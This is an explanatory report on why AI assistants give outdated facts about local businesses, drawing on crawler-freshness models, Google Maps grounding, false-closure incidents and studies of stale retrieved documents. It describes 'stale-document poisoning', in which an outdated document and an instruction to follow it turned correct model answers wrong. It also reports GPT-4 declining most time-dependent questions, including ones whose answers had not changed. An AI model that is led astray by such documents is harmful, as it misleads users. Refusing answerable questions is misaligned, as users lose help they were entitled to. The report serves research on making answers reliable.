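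Updating the business profile doesn't reliably correct outdated AI answers. Map Observer's *Fixing Google AI Overviews Business Hours Errors* (2026) reports that Google's AI answers often show old data even when the owner has a verified profile. That "often" is not a measured rate, and Map Observer writes for marketing agencies and business owners, who are more likely to notice failures than successes. Still, we would expect this pattern if AI answers draw on old web pages as well as the profile.

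### How fresh an index can be

Cho and Garcia-Molina (2000), in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, worked out how much of a copied database is current at any time. Their group at Stanford kept a copy of 42 million web pages, which Google's search engine had used before becoming a commercial product.

Their model uses the same constant change rate λ as the earlier estimates for local facts, so a copy is still correct with probability e^(−λt) at a time t after its last refresh. If the crawler returns at a fixed interval I, the expected share of current records is the average of that probability over the interval:

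(1/I) ∫₀ᴵ e^(−λt) dt = (1 − e^(−λI)) / (λI)

Suppose a record changes on average once every two years, so that λ is 0.5 a year. With a yearly refresh, λI is 0.5 and the current share is (1 − 0.607)/0.5, or about 79%. With a monthly refresh, λI is about 0.042 and the current share is about 98%. Refreshing monthly instead of yearly therefore cuts the outdated share from 21% to 2%. For the service prices that changed at 6.1% a month, the current share would be 70% with a yearly refresh and 97% with a monthly one.

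When λI is small, the formula is close to 1 − λI/2, because a randomly chosen record is on average half an interval old. Cho and Garcia-Molina also use the formula to calculate how much crawling a target requires. To keep 80% of records current, a crawler must visit about twice as often as the records change. Visiting only as often as they change keeps 63% current.

Pages stay more current when the crawler visits at regular intervals. If it visits once a year on average but at random times, the share that is current in the first example drops from 79% to 67%. A system that refreshes a page only when somebody asks for it behaves somewhat like this, and a little-known café's page could go a long time without a refresh.

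The formula covers one copy of the original, but the directory in Tomas's case adds a second. If the directory copies the café's website once a year and the index copies the directory once a month, on unrelated schedules, the shares of time that each copy is right multiply. With λ at 0.5, the index is right 79% × 98% = 77% of the time. Crawling the directory every day would raise this only to about 79%, because the directory's yearly copying causes nearly all of the delay. The date of the last crawl is therefore a poor substitute for an as-of date, the date when a fact was last known to be true, since a page crawled this morning can list a closing time that somebody last checked a year ago.

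Cho and Garcia-Molina tested the constant-rate assumption by crawling about 720,000 pages from 270 websites every day for four months in 1999. For pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely matched the model. This supports the formula for those pages. However, they came from popular sites, and a page can change many times while the opening hours it lists stay the same.

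### Spending a limited crawling budget

A crawler can't visit every page as often as its operator would like. Cho and Garcia-Molina proved that visiting pages in proportion to how often they change never works better than visiting them all equally often, and works worse whenever the pages change at different rates.

Their simplest example has two pages and one crawler visit a day. One page changes once a day and the other changes once in each ninth of a day, both at unpredictable moments. If the crawler visits the slow page at midday, there is a one-half chance that the page has already changed. If it has, the new copy stays correct for the remaining half of the day, so the expected gain is 1/2 × 1/2, or a quarter of a day of correct content. If the crawler instead visits the fast page halfway through one of its nine periods, the chance is again one-half, but the new copy stays correct for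 only 1/18 of a day. The expected gain is 1/36 of a day, one-ninth as much.

A larger example has five pages that change between one and five times a day, and a budget of five visits a day. The visits in the last two rows come from Cho and Garcia-Molina, and the final column shows the result of their formula for each plan.

| Plan | Changes 1× a day | Changes 2× | Changes 3× | Changes 4× | Changes 5× | Pages current |
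|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal visits | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 36.5% |
| In proportion to changes | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 31.7% |
| Most pages current | 1.15 | 1.36 | 1.35 | 1.14 | 0.00 | 37.4% |
| Lowest average age | 0.84 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.09 | 36.2% |

The best plan for freshness never visits the fastest-changing page, but it is only slightly better than visiting every page equally often. The practical lesson is therefore mostly to avoid visiting pages in proportion to how often they change.

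This result is easy to over-apply to local facts. The crawler should give up on a page only when the page changes far faster than the crawler can return, such as a page with today's soup in an index that updates monthly. Opening hours and most prices change much more slowly. When visits greatly outnumber changes, the best number of visits rises with the square root of the page's rate of change, λ, so a price that changes four times as often as a closing time should get twice as many visits. The calculation also treats all pages as equally important, but an operator would probably want to check a hospital pharmacy's hours more often than a florist's.

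The last row of the table has a different goal, which is to minimise average age. Cho and Garcia-Molina define a record's age as zero while it is correct and, once it is wrong, as the time since the original changed. Under this goal, the page that changes fastest gets slightly more visits than the others. Freshness seems the better goal for closing times, since a time wrong since yesterday can strand a visitor as easily as one wrong for a year. Age is more useful for prices, which tend to move further from the old figure as time passes.

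### Web search, maps and merchant feeds

In open web search, the information comes from whoever wrote the page, such as the owner, a directory or a traveller who visited in 2019. A change to the page reaches the assistant only after the crawler updates the index, unless the assistant opens the live page. The model may see a date if the page prints one and the extract includes it. This is the broadest of the three routes, and often the only one that covers a change of owner or a one-day closure.

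A maps database has one record per place, with separate fields for the address, hours and so on. According to Google's developer documentation, *Grounding with Google Maps*, a Gemini model that is asked about a place can send a text search to Google Maps, which covers more than 250 million places. Maps returns information such as addresses, reviews, photographs and opening hours, and the model uses it to write an answer. Developers have to switch the tool on, and Google charges $25 per 1,000 prompts that use it, so an app built on Gemini may answer a question about a café without consulting Maps.

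The tool queries Maps when the user asks a question, so it avoids the wait for a web crawler, but its answer can be no newer than the Maps record. Google calls the data "up-to-date" but gives no refresh interval, and it warns that results "may differ from actual conditions". Owners, reviewers and outside data providers all supply data, so some parts of a record can be older than others.

Google Cloud's *Grounding with Google Maps in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a version of Maps grounding for business customers. It lists opening hours among the properties of a place and suggests questions such as whether a restaurant is open now. The system also offers "place answers", which it derives from user reviews, so an answer about whether a café serves late could depend on a years-old review.

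The documented response gives the developer a link, a title and an identifier for each place, and a similar set for each review. It has no field for the date someone last confirmed the hours, so an app can show where a closing time came from but can't use these fields to show how old that information is. The model may receive more than the developer does, but Google Cloud's sample list of place properties doesn't include such a date either.

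Even the link can be confusing. In Google's own sample response, a sentence saying that a restaurant called CanteenM is open 24 hours links to a source titled "Heaven on 7th Marketplace". A user who followed the link to check the hours would see a different name. The mismatch may be a mistake in the documentation, or one business may operate inside the other.

Developers can combine Maps with Google Search. The Decoder, a technology news site, cites Google's example of a question about live music on Beale Street, where Maps supplies the opening hours and Search supplies the concert times. Google says the combination gave significantly better answers than either source alone in its internal tests. That is plausible, since each source covers facts the other lacks, but a model that uses both may also receive conflicting times, such as 17:00 from Tomas's profile and 18:00 from the directory.

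A merchant feed is a list of products, prices and stock that a shop sends to a platform in a fixed format. It doesn't include other facts about the shop, such as who owns it. Because the shop supplies the data itself, the platform doesn't have to get prices from a directory or wait for a crawler to find them. The feed is only as current as the shop's last update, and a shop whose stock records are wrong will send wrong stock figures. Feeds suit retailers that already keep prices in a computer system, and are much less useful for a café that writes its prices on a board. PPC Land reports that Google's AI Mode, a chatbot-like version of its search engine, draws on a database of 50 billion product listings.

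Google can also ask a business directly. In July 2025, according to PPC Land, it began making automated calls to small businesses on behalf of customers to check prices, waiting times and available appointments. A call gets the current answer from someone who knows it, whereas the copies may be out of date. But it takes up the staff's time and works only when somebody answers the phone.

### How a closure gets into a place database

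Place databases typically store a status for each business, such as open, temporarily closed or permanently closed. The owner may update the status, a customer may report a closure, or the database's operator may check by phone. But an owner who has just shut down has little reason to update a listing, and people who no longer visit a place don't notice that it has closed. A closure can therefore go unrecorded for much longer than a change of hours at a business still trying to attract customers.

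An operator can also infer a closure from signs such as a disconnected phone, an expired website or a sudden lack of reviews. These signs can mislead, as the drop in Foursquare check-ins did in Singapore.

Even an accurate test for closures would wrongly flag many open businesses, because few businesses close in any one month. Suppose a database covers 10,000 businesses and 8% close each year, or about 69 in a month. A test that catches 90% of the closures would find 62 of them. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the open businesses, that adds about 199, so roughly three out of four flagged businesses are still open. The operator needs a second check, such as a phone call, before marking a business as closed.

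Relocation can cause another error. If Tomas moves the café across the street, a database may mark the old address as permanently closed and create a second record for the new address. The old record is accurate about the old address, but an assistant that finds only this record may say that the café has shut.

### Correcting a false closure

In early November 2026, customers began asking Curtis deCarion why Esin Restaurant & Bar in Danville, California, was closing, though it was not. The claim had been appearing in answers from Google's Gemini, according to Novinky.cz's *AI asistent tvrdil, že restaurace končí. Majitel si nápravu sjednal sám* (2026), and deCarion had to arrange the correction himself. Two months earlier, Cleveland Magazine's *Willoughby Bookstore Confronts Google AI Error Claiming It Was Permanently Closed* reported that Google's AI Overview had listed the Viridian Bookshop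 in Ohio as permanently closed while it was still open.

The Danville claim could have arisen in several ways. DeCarion and his wife opened their first Esin in 1998, so an old notice could survive somewhere in 28 years of listings and articles. Gemini could also have confused the restaurant with another business, as Google did with Anna Mae's, or produced the claim without a source. An owner has to work out which of these happened, because each calls for a different correction.

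The sources attached to the answer are the best place to start. Google requires developers who use its Maps tool to show sources directly after the text they support. An owner should save the question, answer, sources and date, since the same search may produce a different result an hour later. If a source is wrong, the owner can ask its publisher to correct it, which may also help with other assistants that read the same page. If the source is accurate but describes another business, the owner can make the address and telephone number prominent on the restaurant's own pages and report the mix-up to the assistant's developer. If the answer has no source, a report to the developer may be the only direct remedy.

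Marking the business as open on its profile may not counter a claim like the one in Danville, because a restaurant that plans to close next month is also open today. A dated notice on the restaurant's website saying that it is staying open would contradict the claim and supply the kind of page that Anna Mae's lacked. An assistant may not find the notice or rely on it over the claim, so the owner can check by repeating the original question over the following days.

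Owners have also lost one place to answer customers. PPC Land reports that in December 2025 Google replaced the public questions and answers on business profiles with a button that produces AI-written answers. Like deCarion, owners often learn of a false claim only when a customer mentions it, and by then others may have gone elsewhere.

Courts offer a slower route to correction. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reported in June that a German court had held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, and that Google was contesting the ruling. Forrester's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (2026) reported that by October two German courts were treating AI answers as the platform's own speech. Forrester argues that confusing one business or person with another can turn true facts into a false answer, so an accurate source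 may not protect the platform much. These rulings could give Google a reason to correct such errors faster in Germany, but they do not bind courts in California.

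## What models do when the page they retrieve is out of date

In experiments, models often follow outdated text in a retrieved page even when they can answer correctly without it. They don't have to repeat the old information, since they may remember the newer fact from training or another page may contradict the old one. A clear statement of when the old information stopped applying helps them avoid the error much more than a date on the page does.

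### Correct answers lost to old documents

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had been reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. They first asked each model every question without a document, then repeated the questions it had answered correctly with one outdated document in the prompt. The poisoning rate is the share of those correct answers that became wrong. It excludes errors the model already made from memory, so it measures only the harm from retrieval.

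On the medical questions, adding an outdated document, labeled with a neutral heading and the document's year, turned 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers and 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's into wrong ones. When the prompt also told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. These figures come from about 50 questions per model, but the effect of the instruction is clear, since it made 19 more answers wrong for each model and corrected none.

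That instruction is similar to a common remedy for fabrication, which is to make the assistant answer only from its sources. A rule that stops a model from inventing a canyon in Peru could also make it repeat an outdated closing time from a 2019 page.

The next table shows the share of correct answers that each open model lost when told to follow the document.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
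|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

Larger models were not consistently safer. In a separate stress test, GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without a document. When given one outdated document, it lost 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine, but only 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy.

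The test is harsher than an ordinary search because each document was a single recommendation under a heading, with no other page to contradict it. In the table's tests, the heading also wrongly described the document as the most current documentation, though removing that label made no detectable difference once the model had been told to follow the document. When the document was current, the open models answered at least 86 of the 87 medical questions correctly, so they can use retrieved text, but they also use it when it no longer applies.

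Asking a model whether a document is outdated doesn't necessarily prevent wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but when it answered questions from them in a separate prompt, it still got 35 of 53 wrong. It also labelled 39 of the 87 current documents as superseded, so the label was not a reliable sign that a document was outdated.

### Dates and validity boundaries

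To test whether models use dates, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals for which an official source showed when the old advice stopped applying. They call this date the validity boundary. Each model saw the same old document twice, once with a question date before the boundary and once with one after it, and chose between the old answer and the new one. A model that used the dates correctly would switch from the old answer to the new one.

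Given only the dates, Qwen2.5-72B made the correct switch in 6 of the 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 7. When the prompt stated the boundary in a sentence, they switched correctly in 50 and 47 cases, and when it gave the boundary in a small table, both did so in all 50. The smaller models improved much less. With only the dates, Qwen2.5-7B gave the old answer 6 percentage points more often before the boundary than after it. With the table, the difference was 42 points.

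This does not quite show that models ignore dates. A 2015 document date and a 2024 question date don't show whether the advice changed in between, so the model has to recall the change or guess. If it is told when the advice changed, it only has to compare two dates.

The large models seem to make that comparison. Ahmed and colleagues copied Qwen2.5-72B's internal state for the earlier question date into the prompt with the later one. This moved the model's preference towards the old answer by 23 logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible outputs. Copying the state for the document's date, which was the same in both prompts, moved it by 0.04. Some of the components involved also helped with ordinary number comparisons, which suggests that the skill is not specific to medicine or law.

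### Ranking newer pages first

A developer can also try to keep old pages away from the model. A re-ranker reorders search results before the model reads them. Ahmed and colleagues scored each document as follows:

score = (similarity + recency)/2 + bonus

Similarity measures how close the document is in meaning to the question, and recency runs from 0 for the oldest document to 1 for the newest. The bonus is 0.1 if the document contains wording about replacing earlier advice, and 0 otherwise.

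One study tested Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o on medical and legal questions, with one current and two outdated documents for each question. With accurate dates, re-ranking the documents lowered poisoning rates of 61% to 70% by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, so more than half the answers were still wrong. Without dates, the change ranged from a 4-point improvement to a 1-point deterioration, and no difference was statistically significant. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never put the current document first, which was worse than ignoring dates.

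In one example, a user asks on 1 April when Tomas's café closes, and the search returns three sources. The café's website and a directory both give 18:00 with no date, while the business profile gives 17:00 and was updated on 3 March. A majority vote would choose 18:00, which is wrong.

The dated profile is much stronger evidence than that vote suggests. If a business has a 20% chance of changing its hours in a year, as assumed earlier, the chance of a change in the 29 days since 3 March is 1 − e^(−0.223 × 29/365), or 1.8%. Even if any such change was back to 18:00, the odds of 18:00 are about 0.018 to 1 before we consider the undated pages.

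Suppose each undated page has a 1/2 chance of predating the café's last change of hours. If 17:00 is still correct, both pages must be old, which has a probability of 1/4. If the café has gone back to 18:00, the pages could show 18:00 whatever their age. The two pages therefore multiply the odds of 18:00 by at most four, to 0.07 to 1, so 17:00 is still about 93% likely. It would take six independent undated pages to make 18:00 the better answer. If the directory copied the website, the two pages count as one, and 17:00 is about 97% likely.

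All of this depends on what Tomas did on 3 March. If he only added a photograph that day and had last set the hours three years earlier, there is a 49% chance that they have changed since he set them. Given the two undated pages, 18:00 could then be as much as 79% likely.

A re-ranker has the same problem. The table below applies the formula with made-up similarity scores, using days instead of years to calculate recency. One version gives the undated pages a recency of zero, and the other uses the date the crawler last fetched each page (10 March for the website and 1 April for the directory).

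| Source | Closing time | Similarity | Score with undated pages at zero | Score with crawl dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 18:00 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Directory | 18:00 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Profile | 17:00 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Ranking by crawl date puts the directory first because a program fetched it that morning, although its closing time dates from February. A re-ranker for local facts therefore needs a date for the hours themselves, and should treat the age of a page without one as unknown.

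### From FreshQA to TREKBENCH

The best-known benchmark for testing models on changing facts is FreshQA, which Tu Vu and colleagues introduced in *FreshLLMs* (2023). Its 600 questions include some whose answers change quickly and some with false premises. The paper also introduced FreshPrompt, which puts Google results into the model's prompt. The number and order of the results both affected how often the model was right.

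Search still helps models on FreshQA. In *Decoupling Search from Reasoning*, Aboah Boateng, MacDonald and colleagues (2026) tested five models that were at least a year old, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models averaged 56.4% without search and 72.6% with their developers' search tools.

Newer models do better, even on harder questions. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested models on 49 FreshQA questions whose answers change quickly and take several steps to work out. With search and high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 scored 85.7%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.5%. Models released since then would probably score higher.

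Models can score higher still on news. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), the best chatbots answered about 95% of newly written news questions correctly, while the best retrieval systems scored roughly 60% on a similar test in 2022. But a news story usually appears in many recent reports, whereas a café's new closing time may appear on just one page.

The FreshQA questions form part of TREKBENCH, a benchmark of 144 questions that Hu and colleagues built to find out why searches fail. GPT-5.4 answered 70.1% of the whole set correctly. Hu and colleagues found that 88.9% of its failures involved a mistake after retrieval, such as choosing the wrong one of two conflicting pages, and 27.8% involved a poor search or missing evidence, with some failures involving both. They also found errors in the benchmark's answer key, 76% of which were answers that had since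 changed.

The controlled part of TREKBENCH gives a model the pages needed for the right answer and then adds misleading ones.

| Pages added to the correct evidence | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 70.1% |
| Outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% |
| Outdated pages and pages on a slightly different question | 55.6% | 61.8% |
| The same mix plus republished and invented claims, with web addresses | 43.1% | 43.1% |
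| The same mix plus republished and invented claims, without web addresses | 34.0% | 34.7% |

Outdated pages alone lowered each model's accuracy by only about six points, far less than in Ahmed and colleagues' tests. The most likely reason is that the models also had the correct page. When two pages disagree, their dates show which is newer, but the date on a single page can't show whether anything has replaced it. Accuracy fell by 7.3 points when Hu and colleagues swapped the timestamps of the correct and outdated pages, so the models do use these dates. The two studies used different models and questions, but together they suggest that an old page does the most harm when it is the only one found, as will often happen with a small business.

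Local searches can also return pages that are recent and accurate but answer a slightly different question, such as the closing notice from the other Anna Mae's, or a ropeway's winter timetable when a user asks in January about July. Hu and colleagues chose such pages to be newer than the correct ones where possible, so a rule that always prefers the latest page would often fail.

The republished pages were old articles with new dates. A directory that prints today's date above a closing time it copied years ago creates the same problem, even if nobody meant to mislead.

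Re-ranking by meaning and date did not help GPT-5.4-mini in the first two mixtures. Adding a separate step in which a model judged each page before answering raised its accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6% in the hostile mixture with web addresses. But the same step lowered accuracy from 55.6% to 52.8% when the misleading pages were natural, so it may not be worth adding for ordinary questions about cafés.

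### Pages that the model never opens

Even a correct page is of little use if the model reads only the short extract in the search results. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested models on 225 facts that had changed after their training cutoffs. On 8 August 2026, for example, they asked GPT-5.6 Luna whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive. The model made one search, received 18 results, opened none and said yes, citing PayPal's website, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

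When Luna used its own search tool, it answered 53.6% of the time without opening a page. In a controlled test of seven model set-ups, answers based only on extracts were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. All the facts had recently changed, so outdated answers would be less common with a mix of changed and unchanged facts.

The comparison alone doesn't prove that opening pages prevents errors, because models may open them more often for certain kinds of question. Walters and colleagues got better evidence by putting the relevant page directly into the prompt. Gemma-4-31B accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about footballers' clubs when it had to find the player's page among the search results, but none when the page was in the prompt. The smaller Qwen3-8B still accepted 8 of 49 with the page in the prompt, down from 16, so reading the right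 page is not always enough.

In those remaining failures, the new club often has some influence on the model before it outputs the old one. Walters and colleagues estimated which club Qwen3-8B ranked higher at each layer. In the failed cases, the new club ranked higher early in the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the last few.

### Old values that stay in the context

An outdated answer can come from the prompt rather than the model's training. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that give a value, such as a meal preference, and then update it several times. The model must give the latest value. Of Qwen2.5-7B's 333 failures on a simple version of the task, 331 were earlier values of the right item, not invented values or values of another item.

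Guo and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to read the current value from the model's internal state. On dialogues where Qwen2.5-7B had answered with an old preference, the classifier gave the current preference an average probability of 84.8%, so the information was available even though the model did not select it.

Their explanation is that several old values can outweigh the current one. A model uses attention scores to decide how much each earlier token affects the next one. In a simplified model with one layer, the odds of choosing the current value c over all k old values are:

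e^(s_c/T) / (e^(s_1/T) + … + e^(s_k/T))

Each s is an attention score, and T controls how strongly differences in score matter. If the current value gets three times the weight of each old value, its probability is 3/4 against one old value but only 3/8 against five, even though its score hasn't changed. If the same thing happens across search results, five copies of an old closing time could outweigh one new notice.

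Guo and colleagues corrected many of these errors by raising the attention scores of the current value and lowering those of the old ones, which increased Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 41.7% to 88.6%. For Qwen2.5-3B, repeating the current value before the question worked slightly better. Both methods relied on a program in which the current value was already identified, so an assistant couldn't use either one to work out which of Tomas's closing times is correct.

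Newer models handle far more updates, but they still fail on complicated histories. Given logs of 2,048 operations, such as parcels moving between warehouse slots, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Both answered all 40 correctly when given only the final state. A café's hours never change that often, but it is still better to give the model only the current record unless the user asks for the history.

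In conversation, users may also assume an outdated fact in their questions. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice that something a user said earlier no longer holds when nobody has said so explicitly. For instance, a user who lived in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new Portland apartment. On direct changes like this one, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the outdated fact 92% of the time when asked about it, but objected only 30% of the time when the question took the old fact for granted. An assistant asked for a plan "since the café is open until six" may therefore plan around that closing time, even if it has already seen the new hours.

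### Using a second model as a judge

A developer could ask another model to check whether the source behind an answer is still current. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested this in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* with 48 internet technical standards that newer ones had replaced. Each judge model received an answer citing the old standard, along with the titles, dates and summaries of both the old and new standards. In some versions of the test, it also received a line from a record of replacements.

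When the record was correct, each judge caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations, but a simple lookup in the record would have caught them all. Shah and colleagues then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it wrongly listed 24 old standards as in force. The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught.

| Judge | No record | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
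|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with an incomplete record than with no record. Most of the missed answers passed without comment, and the more cautious wording "no replacement recorded" helped little, although it was true.

Adding a warning to the record restored most of the catches for three judges, but also brought back their false alarms. The test included 48 older standards that a newer document had updated without replacing. GPT-5.5 wrongly labeled 8 of them as replaced without the record, none with the record alone, and 8 again with the record and a warning. The judges seemed to switch between relying on the record and relying on the texts, without weighing one against the other.

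Place databases could cause the same failure because they often miss closures. If a café's record lists it as open but a page in the search results has the owner's farewell message, a judge might rely on the record alone. A warning that the record may be out of date should make the judge more likely to notice the message, but it could also lead the judge to report that an open business has closed, as happened with Anna Mae's.

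### From guidelines to opening hours

Models follow a single retrieved document, and this is the finding most likely to apply to local businesses. A model rarely remembers a particular café's hours, so it has no correct answer of its own and little reason to doubt the page. When Ahmed and colleagues gave open models a current document for medical questions the models could not answer alone, they answered 97% to 100% correctly. Models would probably follow an outdated page about a café just as readily.

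Poisoning rates in the open models ranged from 17% to 91% depending on the model and subject, and the results don't indicate what the rate would be for opening hours. The judges' results are even less certain for local facts. The judges were good at spotting replacements whose titles closely matched the old ones, but when the titles differed, Claude Opus 4.5 caught only 7 of 15 and Gemma caught 2. By analogy, a judge might miss that a café has a new name and owner, but nobody has tested this.

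Validity boundaries should work for opening hours too, since comparing a visit date with a change date is the same task in any subject, but most cafés, unlike courts, never publish one. If a café's website said "18:00 until 28 February, 17:00 from 1 March", a capable model could give the right time for a visit before or after the change, even from an old copy of the page. It is still unclear whether models would handle a boundary that recurs every year, such as the ropeway's winter timetable.

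## Recognising a claim that has probably expired and deciding to check it

Even a perfect search tool can't correct a café's outdated closing time if the assistant answers from memory. To decide when to search, the assistant has to recognise that closing times change, estimate whether this one has changed by now, and act on the estimate. A model can have one of these abilities without the others.

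### Questions whose answers change

*Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can tell mutable questions, whose correct answers change over time, from evergreen ones, whose answers stay the same. The dataset, EverGreenQA, has 4,757 factual questions. Most came from users of an AI chat assistant, and linguists labelled them and wrote the answers. Because most of the users' questions were mutable, the researchers generated another 1,449 evergreen ones. GPT-4.1 then translated the questions from Russian into English, and from English into five other languages.

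Pletenev and colleagues gave 12 language models ten labelled examples and asked them directly whether each of 1,270 test questions was evergreen. Random guessing would score a weighted F1 of 0.637, on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 0.875 across the languages, Qwen2.5-32B 0.874 and GPT-4.1 0.807, while two versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 did worse than guessing. EG-E5, a much smaller classifier that the researchers trained on the other 3,487 questions, scored 0.906. Some of its lead probably comes from learning the linguists' labelling habits, since it was trained on thousands of their labels rather than shown ten.

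A model's uncertainty was a much weaker guide. Pletenev and colleagues measured it using perplexity and entropy. Entropy is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible next tokens. On a balanced set of 400 questions, the correlation between these measures and whether a question's answer can change was only 0.17 to 0.35. A developer would do better to ask the model directly whether an answer can change than to infer it from the model's uncertainty.

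EG-E5 wrongly treated the number of works Stephen King has written as fixed, and the area of Liechtenstein as changeable. It mistook fixed facts for changeable ones twice as often as the reverse. For a local assistant, that error is less harmful because it leads to an unnecessary search instead of an outdated answer. Some questions can't be classified from their wording alone. The last owner of a permanently closed café will never change, but an assistant can only rely on that if it knows the café has closed.

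A question's type is a poor predictor of whether a particular answer is wrong. Pletenev and colleagues used EG-E5's score alone to predict whether Llama 3.1 8B would answer correctly on six standard question sets. The AUROC, which measures how well a detector separates two classes (0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect), was between 0.47 and 0.52. Mutable questions made up at most 18% of each set, so this was an unfavourable test. Still, the closing times of two neighbouring cafés are equally mutable, so the question's type wouldn't show if only one of them had changed.

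### How long a fact usually lasts

An assistant can improve on a yes-or-no label by estimating how long a fact will stay true. Zhang and Choi (2023) introduced this task, called fact duration prediction, in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*. They turned each question and answer into a statement, added "lasting" and two blanks, and trained BERT, an older language model, to predict the missing duration. Their training examples came from dated histories in Wikidata and from news stories that mention durations, such as the length of a footballer's contract. On time-dependent questions from real Google searches, 65% of the predictions were within three years of the true duration, compared with 11% for a system that always predicted the average.

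They then used the predictions to reduce a question-answering system's confidence:

adjusted confidence = c × P(d ≥ m)

A model's current confidence in a fact should be its original confidence multiplied by the chance that the fact has stayed the same since training. Suppose a model is 90% confident about a museum's opening hours at the time of training, and those hours have a 72% chance of lasting 18 months. After 18 months, its confidence should be 0.9 × 0.72, or about 65%.

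The test used 322 questions, 157 of which had a new answer by 2021. Google's T5, trained on the 2018 answers, got 36.0% right when marked against those answers and 17.4% when marked against the 2021 ones. Zhang and Choi measured its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into groups by confidence. The adjustment reduced this error from 0.265 to 0.131, and from 0.433 to 0.235 for a second system that retrieved passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

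Much of the improvement came from correcting the systems' general overconfidence. When Zhang and Choi spread the same total reduction in confidence evenly over all the answers, the errors fell to 0.180 and 0.259, achieving 63% and 88% of the full improvement. The full method also barely changed how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. T5's AUROC went from 0.766 to 0.765, and the retrieval system's from 0.629 to 0.654. So the method did little to help pick out the expired answers.

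The formula also ignores how long the fact had already lasted when the model learned it. This doesn't matter for facts that are equally likely to change at any time, but it matters for an admission fee that a museum sets every January. If a model learned the fee in November and a user asks about it in February, the fee has probably changed. But the formula leaves the confidence unchanged, because three months is less than the year that the fee usually lasts.

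Zhang and Choi also tried using duration to decide when to search. T5 answered from memory unless its answer was at least 50% likely to have changed, in which case the retrieval system answered from a 2021 copy of Wikipedia. This combination searched on only 46% of the questions and did about as well as using the retrieval system for every question. It got 20.5% right, compared with 19.6%, a difference of about three questions that could easily be chance.

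Zhang and Choi tested GPT-4 on the same questions in 2023. It declined to answer 95% of the questions whose answers had changed and 79% of those whose answers had not. It seems to have identified the questions as time-dependent without being able to distinguish expired answers from current ones.

### A signal of change inside the model

In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) looked for a better estimate in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers each layer computes as the model processes text. They wrote 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts with dated histories in Wikidata. The facts cover heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and owners, the category most useful for local businesses.

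A fact counts as drifted if its recorded answer on the model's cutoff date differs from the one in an April 2026 copy of Wikidata. For example, if one firm owned a brand in September 2022 and another owned it in April 2026, the fact has drifted for a model with a September 2022 cutoff, even if the model never learned who the first owner was.

The detector is a linear probe, one of the simplest kinds of classifier. It takes the hidden state h at the start of the model's answer, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results together, and converts the total into a probability:

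probability of drift = σ(w·h + b)

The weights w and the constant b come from training, and the function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Elbadry and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of six open models, using 80% of the facts, and tested it on the other 20%. They kept all the questions about a fact on the same side of the split, so a probe could not succeed by memorising that fact's label.

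Each question named a year between 2010 and 2026. Drifted facts mostly appeared in questions about years after the cutoff, so a probe could have scored well using the year alone. With all the years included, the AUROC was 0.94 to 0.98. Elbadry and colleagues therefore trained and tested the probes only on questions about years after the cutoff, and the AUROC fell to between 0.80 and 0.93, which is the fairer result. The year might still help a little, since a fact has had more time to change by 2026 than by 2024. But removing the words about time from a set of test questions lowered the average AUROC only from 0.919 to 0.881.

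On the same task, 11 methods based on a model's uncertainty, consistency or correctness had average AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.56, which is close to chance.

### Why confidence misses a well-learned old answer

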